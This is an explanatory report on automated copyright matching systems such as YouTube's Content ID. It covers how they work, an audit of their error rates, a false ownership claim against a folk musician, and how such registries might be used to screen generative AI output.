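# Shared registries and lookup systems for checking AI outputs against protected content

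## Rights, registries and automated matching

Several industries automatically check new material against shared registries. A registry is a database that records protected items, such as songs or brand names, and who claims rights in them. Music has registries of songs and of recordings, the internet's domain-name system has one for trade marks, and large online platforms run their own to check what users upload. A rightsholder (the person or company that owns or controls a right) who wants automatic checking usually supplies a reference file, which is a copy of the work that the system compares with other people's material. If an upload's similarity to the reference file passes a set threshold, the system reports a match. The rightsholder can then make a claim over the upload, often automatically, and the uploader can formally dispute it.

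Companies that offer generative AI now face a version of the same problem, because some of the text, code, music, images and video their models produce closely resembles existing works. Some companies already use their own tools to check output before or soon after the user receives it, which is called output screening. A shared lookup service would let any AI company submit an output, or a compact code computed from it, and find out whether it resembles a registered item and who claims that item. Anyone building such a service would face problems that the older systems faced first, beginning with the way ownership of a single work is divided.

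### One song, many owners

Adele and Paul Epworth wrote "Rolling in the Deep", which Adele and later Aretha Franklin recorded. Copyright law treats the song (the music and words) as one work and each recording as another. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration of Musical Compositions and Sound Recordings*, a composition's author is usually the composer and any lyricist, while a recording's author is usually the performer, the producer who processes the sounds, or both. So this one title involves two writers and at least two sets of recording rights.

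In practice, ownership is divided further. Each writer can assign a share of the composition to a different publisher, and each publisher can appoint a different company to collect its money in each country. Recordings are also divided by territory. XL Recordings released Adele's version in Britain, and Columbia Records released it in the United States. A full record of who owns a song therefore needs a row for every share and territory. Databases try to keep track of these entries with identifiers, which are standard codes for particular items, such as the ISRC for a recording and the ISWC for a composition. A registry needs a reliable link between the two codes before it can pay or notify everybody.

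A song's composition and its recording can have different owners. Oregon VLA's *Copyrights for Music* gives the example of Whitney Houston's hit version of a Dolly Parton song. Houston and her producer profited as owners of the recording, while Parton, as composer, earns a royalty on every record sold. The performer does not always own the recording, either. According to a text published by the University of Oregon, Taylor Swift began re-recording her early albums in 2020 after her former label, Big Machine, refused to sell her the rights in the originals. Two recordings of one song by one singer can belong to different owners, so a matching system has to tell the recordings apart.

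If an AI music generator produces a new voice singing Adele's melody over new instruments, the result may copy the composition without containing any part of an existing recording. A registry that holds only recordings could miss it.

### Same material, owner, unlawful use

An automated claim tends to combine three separate questions: whether the material is the same, who owns it, and whether the use is unlawful. Software can often answer the first well. The second depends on records that people have entered, sometimes wrongly. The third is a legal judgement, and much of the information it depends on is not in the file.

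A German dispute over a drum sample shows how much rights and automated matching can differ. The electronic group Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later the producers of Sabrina Setlur's "Nur mir", among them Moses Pelham, copied two seconds of its rhythm without permission and looped them in the new song. Kraftwerk sued in 1999. According to Klassen-Rock (2026), in *Metall auf Metall*, a Hamburg court ruled for the group in 2004. The case then went five times to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, once to its Constitutional Court and twice to the Court of Justice of the European Union. On 3 September 2026 the Federal Court of Justice finally held that the sample was lawful as a pastiche.

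Moses Pelham's Kraftwerk sample has been lawful since 2021, as Schwarzkopp (2026) reports in *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*. Kraftwerk founder Ralf Hütter points out that the courts had sided with him for the years 2002 to 2021 and that Pelham still owes damages. Because the audio never changed, a matching system would have returned the same result throughout, whether the use was lawful or infringing at the time.

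The courts' test is also awkward for a machine to apply. Under the Federal Court's headnotes, which Beckmann (2026) reproduces in *Volltext BGH liegt vor*, a pastiche must call an existing work to mind, differ from it perceptibly, and use some of its protected elements for a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue with it. It is enough that someone who knows the older work can recognise this. Resemblance is therefore both the ground of the complaint and a condition of the defence, so a high similarity score does not by itself count against the newer work. Lawyers also find the line hard to draw. Germany's recorded-music association complained after the ruling that it was now unclear which commercial samples need a licence.

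The law that applies depends on place as much as date. In *How much can one artist take from another*, Herman (2026) compares the European test with fair use, the flexible American defence that often depends on whether the new work transforms the old one. He finds the two close but not the same. He also notes that British courts need not follow the European test since Brexit, and that many countries outside Europe have no specific exception for pastiche.

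Quotation raises a similar problem, since its lawfulness depends on its purpose and on how much is borrowed. The lawfulness of parody depends on how the new work uses the old one. A licence is a private agreement that leaves no trace in the sound or text, so authorised and pirated copies can match equally well. Copyright also expires, in the European Union generally seventy years after the death of the author, or of the last surviving author of a joint work. A system would need the correct death dates, and would also have to distinguish a modern recording of a Beethoven symphony, which is protected, from the symphony itself, which is not.

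Trade marks, which protect the names and signs of businesses, call for the same kind of weighing. In 2022 the Belgian party Vlaams Belang presented an immigration programme as its "IKEA-Plan", with drawings in the style of the furniture company's assembly instructions. The EU's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-298/23* (2026) requires anyone who relies on free expression in such a case to give specific grounds for using the mark and show that they outweigh its owner's interests. Comparing logos could not supply those grounds. The Court doubted that the party could meet this requirement, but left the national court to verify it.

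### Four ways of finding a match

The strictest method is exact hashing, which uses a function to turn a file of any length into a short code. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one bit gives an unrelated code. False matches are so improbable that engineers ignore them, and a platform can share a hash list (the codes of known files) without sharing the files themselves. But saving a picture at a different quality or trimming a second from a video changes the code, so the file no longer matches. The method therefore suits known files that people keep reposting unchanged.

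A fingerprint is more tolerant, because the software computes it from the content as people hear or see it. One common audio method charts the strength of each pitch at each moment, keeps only the loudest points, and encodes pairs of them as two pitches and the time between them. Compression and background noise leave most of those points in place, so even a few seconds of a recording produce many codes that match the reference file. The method usually misses cover versions, because different performers produce a different pattern of loud points, and large changes of speed or pitch can also prevent a match. If two songs use the same licensed drum loop, the software may correctly find the loop in both and still assign a claim on the second song to someone who owns neither the loop nor that song.

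Text and code are well suited to comparison by word sequence. The software cuts each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words and looks for those runs in the reference collection. A twelve-word sentence contains eight such runs, and replacing its sixth word removes five of them. Lightly edited copying therefore remains detectable in a long passage but quickly becomes hard to detect in a short one. The method misses almost all paraphrases and translations. Stock phrases, legal boilerplate and standard code produce matches that mean little, so designers usually require a fairly long run before flagging a match.

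Similarity of learned representations, or embeddings, reaches furthest. A neural network converts each item into a list of several hundred or more numbers, and its training places similar items near one another. The software then compares two lists, a and b, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

An embedding score compares the lists of numbers that represent two works, and its top value of 1 means that the lists point in the same direction. Embeddings can pick up a paraphrase, a cover version or a cartoon character in a new pose, which stricter methods handle poorly. But they can miss a short copied passage in a long document, because one list has to summarise the whole. They also flag works that share only a subject or a style, which copyright leaves free for anyone to use. The score gives a reviewer little to check, because a similarity of 0.87 doesn't show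 which words were copied, as a word-sequence match would.

A designer can combine the methods, for instance by using embeddings to find candidates and a stricter comparison to confirm them. The designer still has to choose a threshold, and a looser one catches more copies but also produces more false flags.

### Coverage, recall and precision

Coverage is the share of protected items that a registry holds in usable form. Recall is the share of real copies that a system catches. The two are linked by a simple product:

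share of copies caught = share of works registered × share of registered copies detected

Suppose a registry holds 40% of the relevant works and its matcher detects 95% of the copies of the works it holds. The system catches 38% of all copies. A perfect matcher would raise that only to 40%, while doubling the registry's coverage would raise it to 76%. A vendor who advertises a 95% detection rate may be accurate about the matcher but still give a buyer little idea of what share of all copies the system catches.

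The product is exact only if people copy registered and unregistered works equally often. If they copy hits more than obscure songs, a registry full of hits catches more than its raw coverage suggests. The average can also hide large differences between rights holders. A record company with its whole catalogue on file would get the full 95%, while a musician with nothing on file would get zero. This is one way a shared system can drift into capture, serving its largest participants at the expense of the rest.

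Precision is the share of a system's flags that are correct, and it depends heavily on how rare real copies are. Suppose one in a thousand of ten million AI outputs contains a copy of a registered work. A matcher that detects 95% of those copies correctly flags 9,500 outputs. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other outputs, it adds about 9,990 false flags, and its precision is just under half.

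A flag that correctly identifies a copy may still concern a lawful use. If a fifth of those 9,500 true copies were lawful quotations or licensed uses, about 39% of all the flags would concern an unlawful use. These numbers are invented, but published accuracy figures nearly always measure whether content matches, and a reader who takes them as rates of infringement will overestimate the system.

### Why platforms built filters

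In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 gives platforms a "safe harbour" from liability for their users' infringements, provided that they remove material on receiving a specific notice from the rightsholder. Sag (2017), in *Internet Safe Harbors and the Transformation of Copyright Law*, argues that this protection loosened the tie between copyright law and what stays online, because platforms have little reason to ask whether either the upload or the notice is justified. In 2008 YouTube took down several of John McCain's presidential campaign advertisements after dubious copyright notices, although the campaign had a strong fair-use argument for its snippets of debate footage. Restoring the advertisements took ten days, and most users never file a counter-notice to contest a removal.

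The safe harbour does not require filters. Grosse Ruse-Khan (2020), in *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online*, suggests that it can discourage them, since a platform that monitors uploads may become liable for infringements it notices and leaves up. He attributes the spread of filters such as YouTube's Content ID partly to a wish to avoid lawsuits and pre-empt stricter laws, but more to money. A rightsholder can let a matched upload stay online and run advertising against it, and the platform keeps part of the revenue.

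Article 17 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms directly liable for what users upload without authorisation. A platform escapes liability if it has made best efforts to obtain a licence and to keep out specific works for which rightsholders have given it the necessary information, and has acted quickly on notices. Services less than three years old with turnover below €10 million have lighter duties. The article also forbids blocking lawful uploads, protects quotation, criticism, parody and pastiche by name, and requires a complaints procedure with human review.

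These duties conflict, and the European Commission's 2021 guidance tried to reconcile them. According to elawnora's *Commission unveils Article 17 Guidance* (2021), the Commission recommended limiting automatic blocking before publication to manifest infringements, such as exact or merely technically altered copies of whole works. The final text also let rightsholders earmark content for stricter treatment. Wolters Kluwer's *European Commission back-tracks on user rights in Article 17 Guidance* objects that this exception is broad enough to defeat the rule, and Communia's *A closer look at the final Commission guidance* warns that it would push platforms into blocking uploads that do not manifestly infringe.

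Poland had asked the EU's highest court to annul the filtering duty. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-401/19* (2022) upheld the duty and accepted that platforms must in practice use automatic recognition tools. But the court held that a filter that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression, and that no law may oblige a platform to block material if establishing that it is unlawful would require an independent legal assessment. This limits automatic blocking mostly to plain copies, which the software recognizes best. Germany went further and wrote numerical limits for short uses into its own version of the law.

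### Uploaded copies and generated material

All of these rules assume that a user posts a file, such as a copy of a film, and the platform compares it with the original. With generative AI, the company's own model makes the file, so a safe harbour for material that users select fits poorly, as does Article 17, which refers to works "uploaded by its users". In 2026, a German court found the developer of an AI music generator at fault, according to the headline of Euronews' *German court rules AI music generator Suno broke copyright rules* (2026).

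The copy itself also tends to look different. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers to better predict its training material. The model mostly learns general patterns, but it can memorise some items, particularly ones that occur many times in the data, meaning it retains them closely enough to reproduce them. It may reproduce an item whole, with a few words changed, or as a familiar melody with new lyrics. Exact hashes are almost useless against such output, and fingerprints work only where the model has reproduced the sound or picture itself, not just the tune or the character.

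Protected material can also reach an output without memorisation. A user may paste it into the request. A chatbot may also retrieve an article from the web and use it to compose an answer, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), which advises the Court of Justice in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google, addresses this route separately from training, and addresses as a further question whether the chatbot's answer is itself a reproduction of the retrieved article.

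The origin of an output matters because copyright forbids copying, and resemblance alone does not infringe. Two people who independently write the same short tune have not infringed each other's rights. The source of an uploaded film is not seriously in doubt, but whether a generated tune was copied may depend on whether the model trained on the older song. A registry has no record of that, though the AI company may. In the Hungarian case, Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that the publisher's articles had been used to train Google's models, so he treated the questions about training as hypothetical.

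## YouTube's Content ID

Content ID compares videos uploaded to YouTube with works that rightsholders have registered. YouTube launched it in 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued the platform for $1 billion over infringing uploads and record labels threatened similar action. It is now the largest automated copyright system in the world and made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Evidence of how well it works comes from figures YouTube has published since 2021 and from tests in which four researchers in business and law uploaded thousands of pieces of music whose legal status they already knew.

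### One upload, step by step

When someone uploads a birthday video with a hit song playing in the background, the record company has usually already registered the song with Content ID. According to YouTube's copyright transparency report for late 2023, a company with access to Content ID signs an agreement and delivers a reference file for each work, with its title and ownership details. YouTube's software computes a fingerprint from the file. The company also enters the countries where it holds the rights and what should happen to a matching video in each.

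The software then checks the party video's soundtrack in two stages, according to a patent by Google employees described in *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement* (Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues, 2026). The first stage, Audio ID, looks for the same recording. If it finds none, the second stage, Melody ID, compares the tune, which lets the system catch cover versions.

One video can receive several claims because the database holds separate entries for recordings and compositions. A party video, for example, might receive one claim from Sony's record company and another from Warner's publishing business. When a match is uncertain, the software queues it for the rightsholder to review. YouTube also lets some rightsholders manually claim videos that the software missed.

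Each rightsholder chooses in advance whether to block a matching video, track its viewing figures or monetise it through advertising. More than 90% of claims lead to monetisation. YouTube had paid rightsholders more than $9 billion in advertising money through Content ID by the end of 2022 and more than $12 billion by the end of 2024, or very roughly $1.5 billion a year. However, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, any active claim on a Short (a vertical video) of one to three minutes blocks it, whatever the rightsholder chose. A mistaken claim therefore takes such a Short offline, whereas on a longer video it usually costs the maker advertising money.

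YouTube warns uploaders during the upload if a claim is likely. They can leave the claim in place, mute the song, cut the segment or replace the music, and some can share the revenue. *YouTube gives creators 4 AI tracks to clear music copyright claims* (Rijo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that uploaders outside the European Economic Area could also swap a claimed song for an AI-generated instrumental. YouTube had not explained who owns those tracks or why it excluded that area.

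An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it with the claimant. YouTube gives the claimant 30 days to release the claim, reinstate it or file a formal removal request under copyright law. If the claimant does nothing, the claim expires. If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file a removal request. If a claim blocks the video, eligible uploaders can skip the dispute and appeal immediately.

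A valid removal request takes the video down and adds a formal mark, called a copyright strike, to the uploader's account. The claimant can schedule the removal a week ahead, which gives the uploader time to avoid the strike by withdrawing the appeal or deleting the video. After a removal, the uploader can send a counter-notice. YouTube then restores the video unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has started court action. A claimant who uses all the time allowed can take 37 days in total to respond to a dispute and an appeal. YouTube holds the video's advertising revenue during that time and pays it to the side that wins.

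Few Content ID claims reach the last stages of the dispute process. Between July and December 2023, rightsholders made 1,016 million claims. Uploaders disputed 4.2 million of them and won 2.8 million of those disputes. They did not appeal 94% of the disputes they lost. Uploaders won 54% of the 179,008 appeals, some of which skipped the dispute step. Only 13,486 appeals ended in a removal, and uploaders filed counter-notices against 2,996 of those removals. The success rate on appeal suggests that uploaders also had good cases in some of the 1.3 million lost disputes they didn't appeal, although those who appealed probably had better cases than average.

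Content ID's software checks only whether an upload matches registered material. The system relies on rightsholders' own entries to identify the owner, and nobody considers whether the use is lawful unless the uploader objects. YouTube says it cannot determine facts such as who holds a copyright or whether an uploader has a licence. It also does not require rightsholders to enter a copyright's expiry date, so a composition can keep producing claims after its protection ends, until its former owner updates the entry or an uploader disputes a claim.

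### Three levels of access

Most rightsholders cannot use Content ID directly. YouTube offers three main tools and assigns them according to how often people repost a rightsholder's work and what resources the rightsholder has. The table gives YouTube's figures for the second half of 2023.

| Tool | Who can use it | What it does | Active users | Claims or removal requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | Any logged-in user | Asks YouTube to remove particular videos | 169,424 | 1.5 million |
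| Copyright Match Tool | Members of YouTube's revenue-sharing programme and people who have filed a valid removal request (3.1 million channels) | Finds possible copies and lists them for the user to act on | 98,503 | 2.2 million |
| Content ID | Approved studios, labels, collecting societies and service providers (7,791) | Scans uploads and claims matches automatically | 4,511 | 1,016 million |

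On average, a web-form user filed nine requests in those six months, while a Content ID user made about 225,000 claims. The Copyright Match Tool uses the same matching technology as Content ID, but its users must decide what to do about each match and cannot collect the advertising money. An independent musician who finds her song in a popular video can have the video removed or leave it up, whereas a major label can leave it up and earn from it.

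Smaller rightsholders can reach Content ID indirectly, through a music distributor or another firm that manages claims for a fee or a share of the revenue. YouTube points applicants to a directory of such firms. Arnórsson and colleagues note that the firms have their own eligibility rules and may handle only part of an artist's catalogue. They add that some artists may reasonably decide the likely income would not cover the cost.

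Direct access has also become rarer. YouTube counted over 9,000 Content ID partners in late 2022 but only 7,626 by 2025. It says it regularly checks whether partners still need the tool and moves some to a simpler one.

### The figures for 2025

Content ID processed 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Of the 7,626 rightsholders with access, 4,454 used it, averaging about 562,000 claims each and accounting for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the platform. The remaining actions came through other channels, including the web form, used by 295,531 people, and the Copyright Match Tool, used by 173,338.

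Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the year's roughly 2.5 billion claims (0.51%) and won 67.42% of those disputes. Claimants therefore gave up roughly 8.66 million claims, about 23,700 a day, or 0.35% of all claims. The remaining 4.2 million disputes failed at the first step, but uploaders who went on to appeal won 75% of the time. In 10,698 cases, the rightsholder had to go to court or see the video restored. Fewer than 1% of those cases led to a lawsuit, so at most about a hundred claims reached court.

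Most Content ID claims are automated. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that rightsholders made 0.31% of their claims by hand that year, or about 6.9 million. Uploaders disputed 1.13% of the manual claims and 0.54% of the automated ones. TorrentFreak suggests that human intervention triggers more complaints. The higher rate could also reflect more difficult material, if people claim by hand the unclear cases that the software has passed over.

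### A test with 15,740 uploads

YouTube's figures on claims and disputes don't measure how many claims were wrong or how many copies went unclaimed. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded music whose legal status they knew and recorded how Content ID responded. *Out of Tune?*, a public abstract of their work, reports that the system claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. The details below come from the July 2026 draft by Arnórsson and colleagues, which they label preliminary, so its figures may change.

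The team privately uploaded 15,740 videos, each with a blank screen and a music soundtrack. For every claim, they collected the claimant's name, the right asserted, the countries covered and the action chosen. They could also see when Content ID had finished checking a video, so they could treat the absence of a claim as a result. Their findings are based on three samples.

| Sample | What a perfect system would do | What Content ID did (preliminary) |
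|---|---|---|
| 4,000 commercial recordings under copyright | Claim all of them | Claimed 2,186 (54.65%) and missed 1,814 (45.35%) |
| 790 freely licensed recordings of classical works out of copyright | Claim none of them | Claimed 359 (45.44%) |
| 630 early twentieth-century compositions, all protected in the EU but only some in the United States | Apply claims in the United States only to works protected there | 62.0% of claims on works protected in the United States applied there, as did 49.1% of claims on works no longer protected there |

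For the first sample, the researchers began with 907,473 tracks from a website that sorts Spotify's music into 6,201 genres. They drew 4,000 tracks from across the range of popularity, kept the proportion of major-label music the same, and uploaded a 30-second excerpt of each. The second sample was mostly concert recordings that the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston has released under a free licence. The rest came from two pianists' websites. YouTube's rules exclude such recordings from Content ID, so any claim on them was an error. The third sample used differences in national law. Shostakovich's First Symphony, published in 1927, is out of copyright in the United States, while his Fifth, published in 1939, is not. Both remain protected in the EU until 2045.

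### Large labels and the missing claims

When Content ID claimed one of the protected recordings, it identified the right work 97.9% of the time. The researchers checked the title of the work, not the claimant, because distributors often make claims in their own names on behalf of labels. They could not listen to the reference files, so some of the remaining 2.1% may be due to mislabelled files rather than faulty matches.

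The 45% that drew no claim are harder to explain by weak matching. A 2007 study by Google engineers found that a similar music-matching technology recognised between 90% and 99.7% of recordings, depending on the length and clarity of the excerpt. If Content ID performs in that range, the audit implies that between 54% and 60% of the recordings it could recognise drew a correct claim. In the terms used earlier, the matcher's recall is high but effective coverage is low. Effective coverage here depends on rightsholders' choices as well as the database's contents, because some rightsholders may have registered a work and chosen not to claim it.

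Content ID claimed about 90% of the recordings from the three major labels (Universal, Sony and Warner) and about 51% of the rest. After adjusting for the country where each recording was registered, the figures were about 94% and 57%. The chance of a claim also rose with popularity, by about 67 percentage points from the least to the most popular independent recordings but only about 25 for major-label ones. Content ID therefore claimed most obscure major-label songs but missed most obscure independent ones.

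Many of the independent claims went through other companies. The major labels published about 8% of the sampled tracks but appeared as claimants in 36% of the claims, probably because smaller labels sign distribution deals with them. The distributors Believe, CD Baby and TuneCore together accounted for about a fifth of the claims. So the indirect route works for some independent artists, but they pay a fee and depend on companies that may also be competitors.

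It is unclear why the other half go unclaimed. In their public abstract, Bechtold and colleagues attribute the imbalance primarily to YouTube's access policies. In the later draft they are more cautious, saying they cannot observe whether YouTube turned a rightsholder away, a distributor was too expensive, or the owner never wanted to claim. These explanations call for different remedies, and the audit cannot show how much of the gap each one accounts for.

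The 45% probably overstates the share of actual copies that Content ID misses. The sampled tracks came from across the catalogue, whereas people who add music to videos tend to choose popular songs, for which Content ID works better. The lower rate would mostly reflect those songs, so it doesn't mean that Content ID works better for independent musicians.

### Claims on music that is free to use

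The 790 classical videos should have drawn no claims, but 359 of them drew a total of 417. The system named the right composition in 92.6% of these claims but never the right recording. For example, it might identify a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as another musician's 2010 recording.

The researchers conclude that the technology is generally accurate and that the errors come mainly from the information rightsholders supply. That seems too generous for the classical sample. About 70% of the claims (295 of 417) asserted rights in a recording, and each of them pointed to a recording other than the one in the video. Only the recording could have an owner, so identifying the right piece of music was not enough. Two competent pianists playing the same notes at similar speeds produce very similar sounds, and a fingerprint designed to match despite noise and compression may not distinguish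 them. Someone may instead have registered the free recording under a different performer's name, which the audit can't rule out.

False claims of ownership also played a part. LatinAutorPerf was the most frequent claimant, appearing in 81 of the 417 claims, followed by UMPG Publishing with 40. According to the draft, LatinAutorPerf asserted rights in compositions that it neither owned nor represented. For example, one of the entries behind its claims credited a piece by Haydn, written more than two hundred years ago, to Bartók, who died in 1945. Arnórsson and colleagues also found several online discussions in which video makers complained about LatinAutorPerf.

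The researchers stated beforehand that errors scattered across many claimants would suggest careless records, while errors concentrated in a few would suggest deliberate or negligent misuse. The result was between the two. A fifth of the claims named one entity, which fits what lawyers call copyfraud, a false assertion of copyright over free works. The other four-fifths involved dozens of publishers and labels, many of them reputable. In their earlier abstract, the researchers had said that "copyright trolls" drove the excess claims, a stronger conclusion than these numbers support.

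### One catalogue, many countries

Content ID lets a rightsholder limit a claim to particular countries, and the researchers used the third sample to test whether rightsholders do so. They estimated whether each composition was still protected in the United States in three ways: from publication dates, from the notes of a large online score library, and by using GPT-5 with web search. Based on the GPT-5 estimates, 49.1% of the claims on compositions that were out of copyright in the United States still applied there.

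The rate for works that were protected there was only slightly higher, at 62.0%. Part of the difference arose because some composers have both more protected works and more attentive publishers. Among works by the same composer, a protected composition was only 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to draw an American claim than an unprotected one. The gap is probably small because publishers set the countries for a composer's whole catalogue at once and do not check each piece.

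This result depends on automated estimates of copyright status, which are hard to get right for works of that period because American protection can depend on whether someone renewed a registration decades ago or where a score first appeared. Misclassified works would make Content ID's claims appear to follow copyright law less closely than they do. But all three methods gave similar results, and a shortage of reliable dates would affect YouTube as well as the researchers. The 38% of claims that left out the United States although the work was protected there are not necessarily errors, since another publisher may hold the American rights.

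### Why 0.5% is not an error rate

Most uploaders have little reason to dispute a Content ID claim, because it usually leaves the video online and redirects advertising money that many of them were not earning anyway. Those who do lose money may not know whether the claim is valid, since that may depend on a pianist's licence terms or the year a composer died. An unfounded dispute can also end in a removal request and a strike against the uploader's account, a risk the claimant does not face. YouTube nonetheless presents the rarity of disputes, and uploaders' success in them, as signs that the process works.

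The digital-rights group EFF interviewed three long-standing video creators for a white paper and argued that YouTube's dominance and fear of the law and of large media companies keep creators from challenging Content ID. Three interviews cannot show how common that fear is. The point about dominance is easier to accept. In its reply to YouTube's first transparency report, EFF noted that unhappy users cannot express their dissatisfaction by leaving, because no comparable platform exists.

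The number of disputes that uploaders win is not a reliable measure of mistaken claims either. A claim lapses if the claimant does not respond to a dispute within 30 days, and YouTube counts a lapse as a win for the uploader. In a small study by Berkowitz (2023), which Arnórsson and colleagues cite, claimants explicitly accepted 8 of 29 disputes and let the other 21 expire. Some of the 8.66 million claims reversed in 2025 may therefore have been valid.

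The reversal rate of 0.35% is nevertheless closer to a lower limit on the share of wrongful claims than to an estimate of it. If only one wrongly claimed uploader in ten had disputed and won, there would have been about 87 million wrongful claims in 2025, or 3.5% of the total. Nobody outside YouTube knows the true share, and YouTube does not publish the results of independent checks on a random sample of claims, which would measure it directly. Dispute rates also exclude copies that Content ID misses, since there is no claim to dispute.

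The audit's 45% is the chance that Content ID claims a freely usable classical recording. It can't supply the missing error rate, which is the chance that a given claim is wrong, because that also depends on how many uploads contain such music. Suppose that out of every 1,000 videos with music, 990 used commercial recordings like those in the first sample and 10 used free classical recordings like those in the second. At the audit's rates, the system would make about 541 claims on the first group and 5 on the second, so fewer than 1% of its claims would be wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 videos used free recordings, between 8% and 9% of the claims would be wrong.

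Those proportions are invented, and real uploads differ in ways the audit did not try to reproduce. Classical music is unusually difficult because the database may hold dozens of recordings of a single piece. Most videos also contain talk, noise or original music, whereas the test videos contained only the excerpt. However, the audit left out wrongful claims on quotation, parody and licensed use. Its results show that Content ID makes serious mistakes with a certain kind of music, but not how often it makes mistakes overall.

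### Why YouTube restricts access

YouTube defends limiting access to Content ID mainly by pointing to the damage that one bad reference file can do. A false request on the web form affects one or a few videos, while a false reference file can produce thousands of claims before anyone notices. In YouTube's example, a news channel registered public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover, which led to claims against other channels that had used the same footage, including NASA's.

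Many bad reference files come from honest mistakes. A talk show may register a whole episode that includes a clip of a guest's film, and then claim the film-maker's own upload. Other partners have registered bird song, common sound effects or songs built on a beat that many musicians have licensed. YouTube uses automated checks, backed by human reviewers, to find problem files. When it removes a file, it releases every claim based on that file. YouTube also says that companies with access need trained staff, because conflicting ownership records can harm other rightsholders.

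YouTube also argues that open tools attract abuse. In 2025 its reviewers judged more than 6% of removal requests on the public web form to be likely false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other removal tools. Some senders pretend to be a celebrity or a company, and others try to remove a rival's video or bury criticism. YouTube gives no equivalent figure for Content ID claims, so these removal-request figures are little evidence of how honestly the approved partners behave.

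About three million channels can use the Copyright Match Tool, and in late 2023 reviewers judged only 0.96% of the removal requests made through it to be abusive. Requiring a record of valid requests or membership of the revenue-sharing programme seems to keep out most bad actors without limiting access to a few thousand companies. The same people might behave worse with Content ID, though, because, unlike the simpler tool, it could let them steal advertising money.

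Arnórsson and colleagues share some of YouTube's concern, but they base it on failures inside the restricted system. LatinAutorPerf had access to Content ID, directly or through someone else, and could enter ownership details that were plainly wrong. The researchers infer that YouTube verifies too little of what its approved partners enter. If YouTube admitted many more people on the same terms, more people could register works they do not own and collect revenue until somebody objected. Uploaders dispute about one claim in 200, and claimants can release claims they cannot defend, so such a scheme could make money for some time.

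The team also suggests that the limits may come from the platform's pursuit of profit. In a simple economic model, a profit-seeking platform will usually admit too few rightsholders and spend too little on checking their data, even where the law would call for more of both. Better checking costs the platform money, while the benefit goes largely to small rightsholders and to uploaders with valid complaints. One remedy the team suggests is to give small rightsholders access to the matching without the automatic power to block or monetise, so that anyone submitting a fraudulent entry would have much less to gain.

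## False ownership claims against independent musicians

Some ownership entries in Content ID are false, and people have made money by entering them deliberately. Murphy Campbell, a North Carolina folk singer who performs traditional ballads, encountered a false entry in March 2026. According to Public Radio East's *They live in these songs* (2026), she wants to preserve the sound of the mountains where she lives.

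### Fake covers, then a claim

In January 2026 Campbell found songs on her Spotify profile that she had recorded but never uploaded there, and the vocals sounded wrong. She concluded that someone had taken her performances from YouTube, used them to make AI covers, and released those under her name. For *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, O'Brien (2026) ran one of the songs, "Four Marys", through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably AI-generated. Campbell pestered the streaming services until most of the fakes came down, but at least one stayed on Spotify under a second artist profile with her name.

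The claims on Campbell's own videos began on 25 March, the day *Rolling Stone* published an article about the fake covers impersonating her. Someone using the name "Murphy Rider" uploaded videos to YouTube through Vydia, a music distributor with access to Content ID. The videos were never public, but the uploader used them to claim the music in several of Campbell's videos. YouTube notified her that she was now "sharing revenues with the copyright owners" of the music in her performance of "Darling Corey".

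All the songs were in the public domain, so nobody could own the compositions. One of them, "In the Pines", dates back to at least the 1870s. Only the recordings could have an owner, and Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) points out that the owner was Campbell.

Vydia released the claims and banned the uploader. Its founder, Roy LaManna, told O'Brien that Vydia had no connection with the entity behind the AI covers and that the two incidents were separate. Some later accounts treat them as one. For example, Premier Guitar's *Ghost in the Machine* reports that the AI covers were distributed through Vydia and then used as the basis for the claims. O'Brien found the timing suspicious, but no published evidence links the two incidents.

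LaManna also argued on LinkedIn that AI could have played no part in the claims, because nobody can copyright AI output and a YouTube claim needs an exact match, which an AI imitation would not produce. But a false entry can get into the database even if nobody can legally own the recording. The wrong claims on classical recordings in the audit also suggest that Content ID does not always need an exact match, so an AI cover modelled closely on Campbell's playing might have matched her videos too.

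But LaManna thinks someone noticed that Campbell's recordings were missing from the fingerprint databases and "exploited the system to file the song first". If so, the reference file was probably a plain copy of her audio, and the uploader did not need AI. Outsiders cannot check this, because the videos were private and YouTube declined to comment.

### Vydia's error rate

LaManna defended Vydia's record with a figure. Of more than 6 million claims the company had made through Content ID, he said, 0.02% were found to be invalid, which he called "amazing" by industry standards. That is about 1,200 claims. Neither O'Brien nor Music Business Worldwide reports how Vydia decides that a claim is invalid, but it can only count the wrong claims that come to its attention:

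share found invalid = share of claims that are wrong × share of wrong claims that come to light

Vydia's figure is consistent with different true rates of wrong claims, depending on how many come to light. The true rate is 0.02% if all of them do, 0.2% (12,000 claims) if one in ten does, and 2% (120,000 claims) if one in a hundred does.

Uploaders appear to let many wrong claims pass. In 2025 they disputed 0.51% of Content ID claims but contested 9.9% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, according to YouTube figures reported in Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). Part of the difference is that the web form attracts more false requests, but people also have more reason to object when they lose a video than when they lose a few dollars of advertising money.

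Vydia's figure is also low compared with YouTube's overall rate. Uploaders won disputes over 0.35% of all claims on YouTube in 2025, and at that rate Vydia would have given up about 21,000 claims, not 1,200. Vydia's claims may be unusually accurate. Its figure may also leave out lapsed claims, which YouTube's includes.

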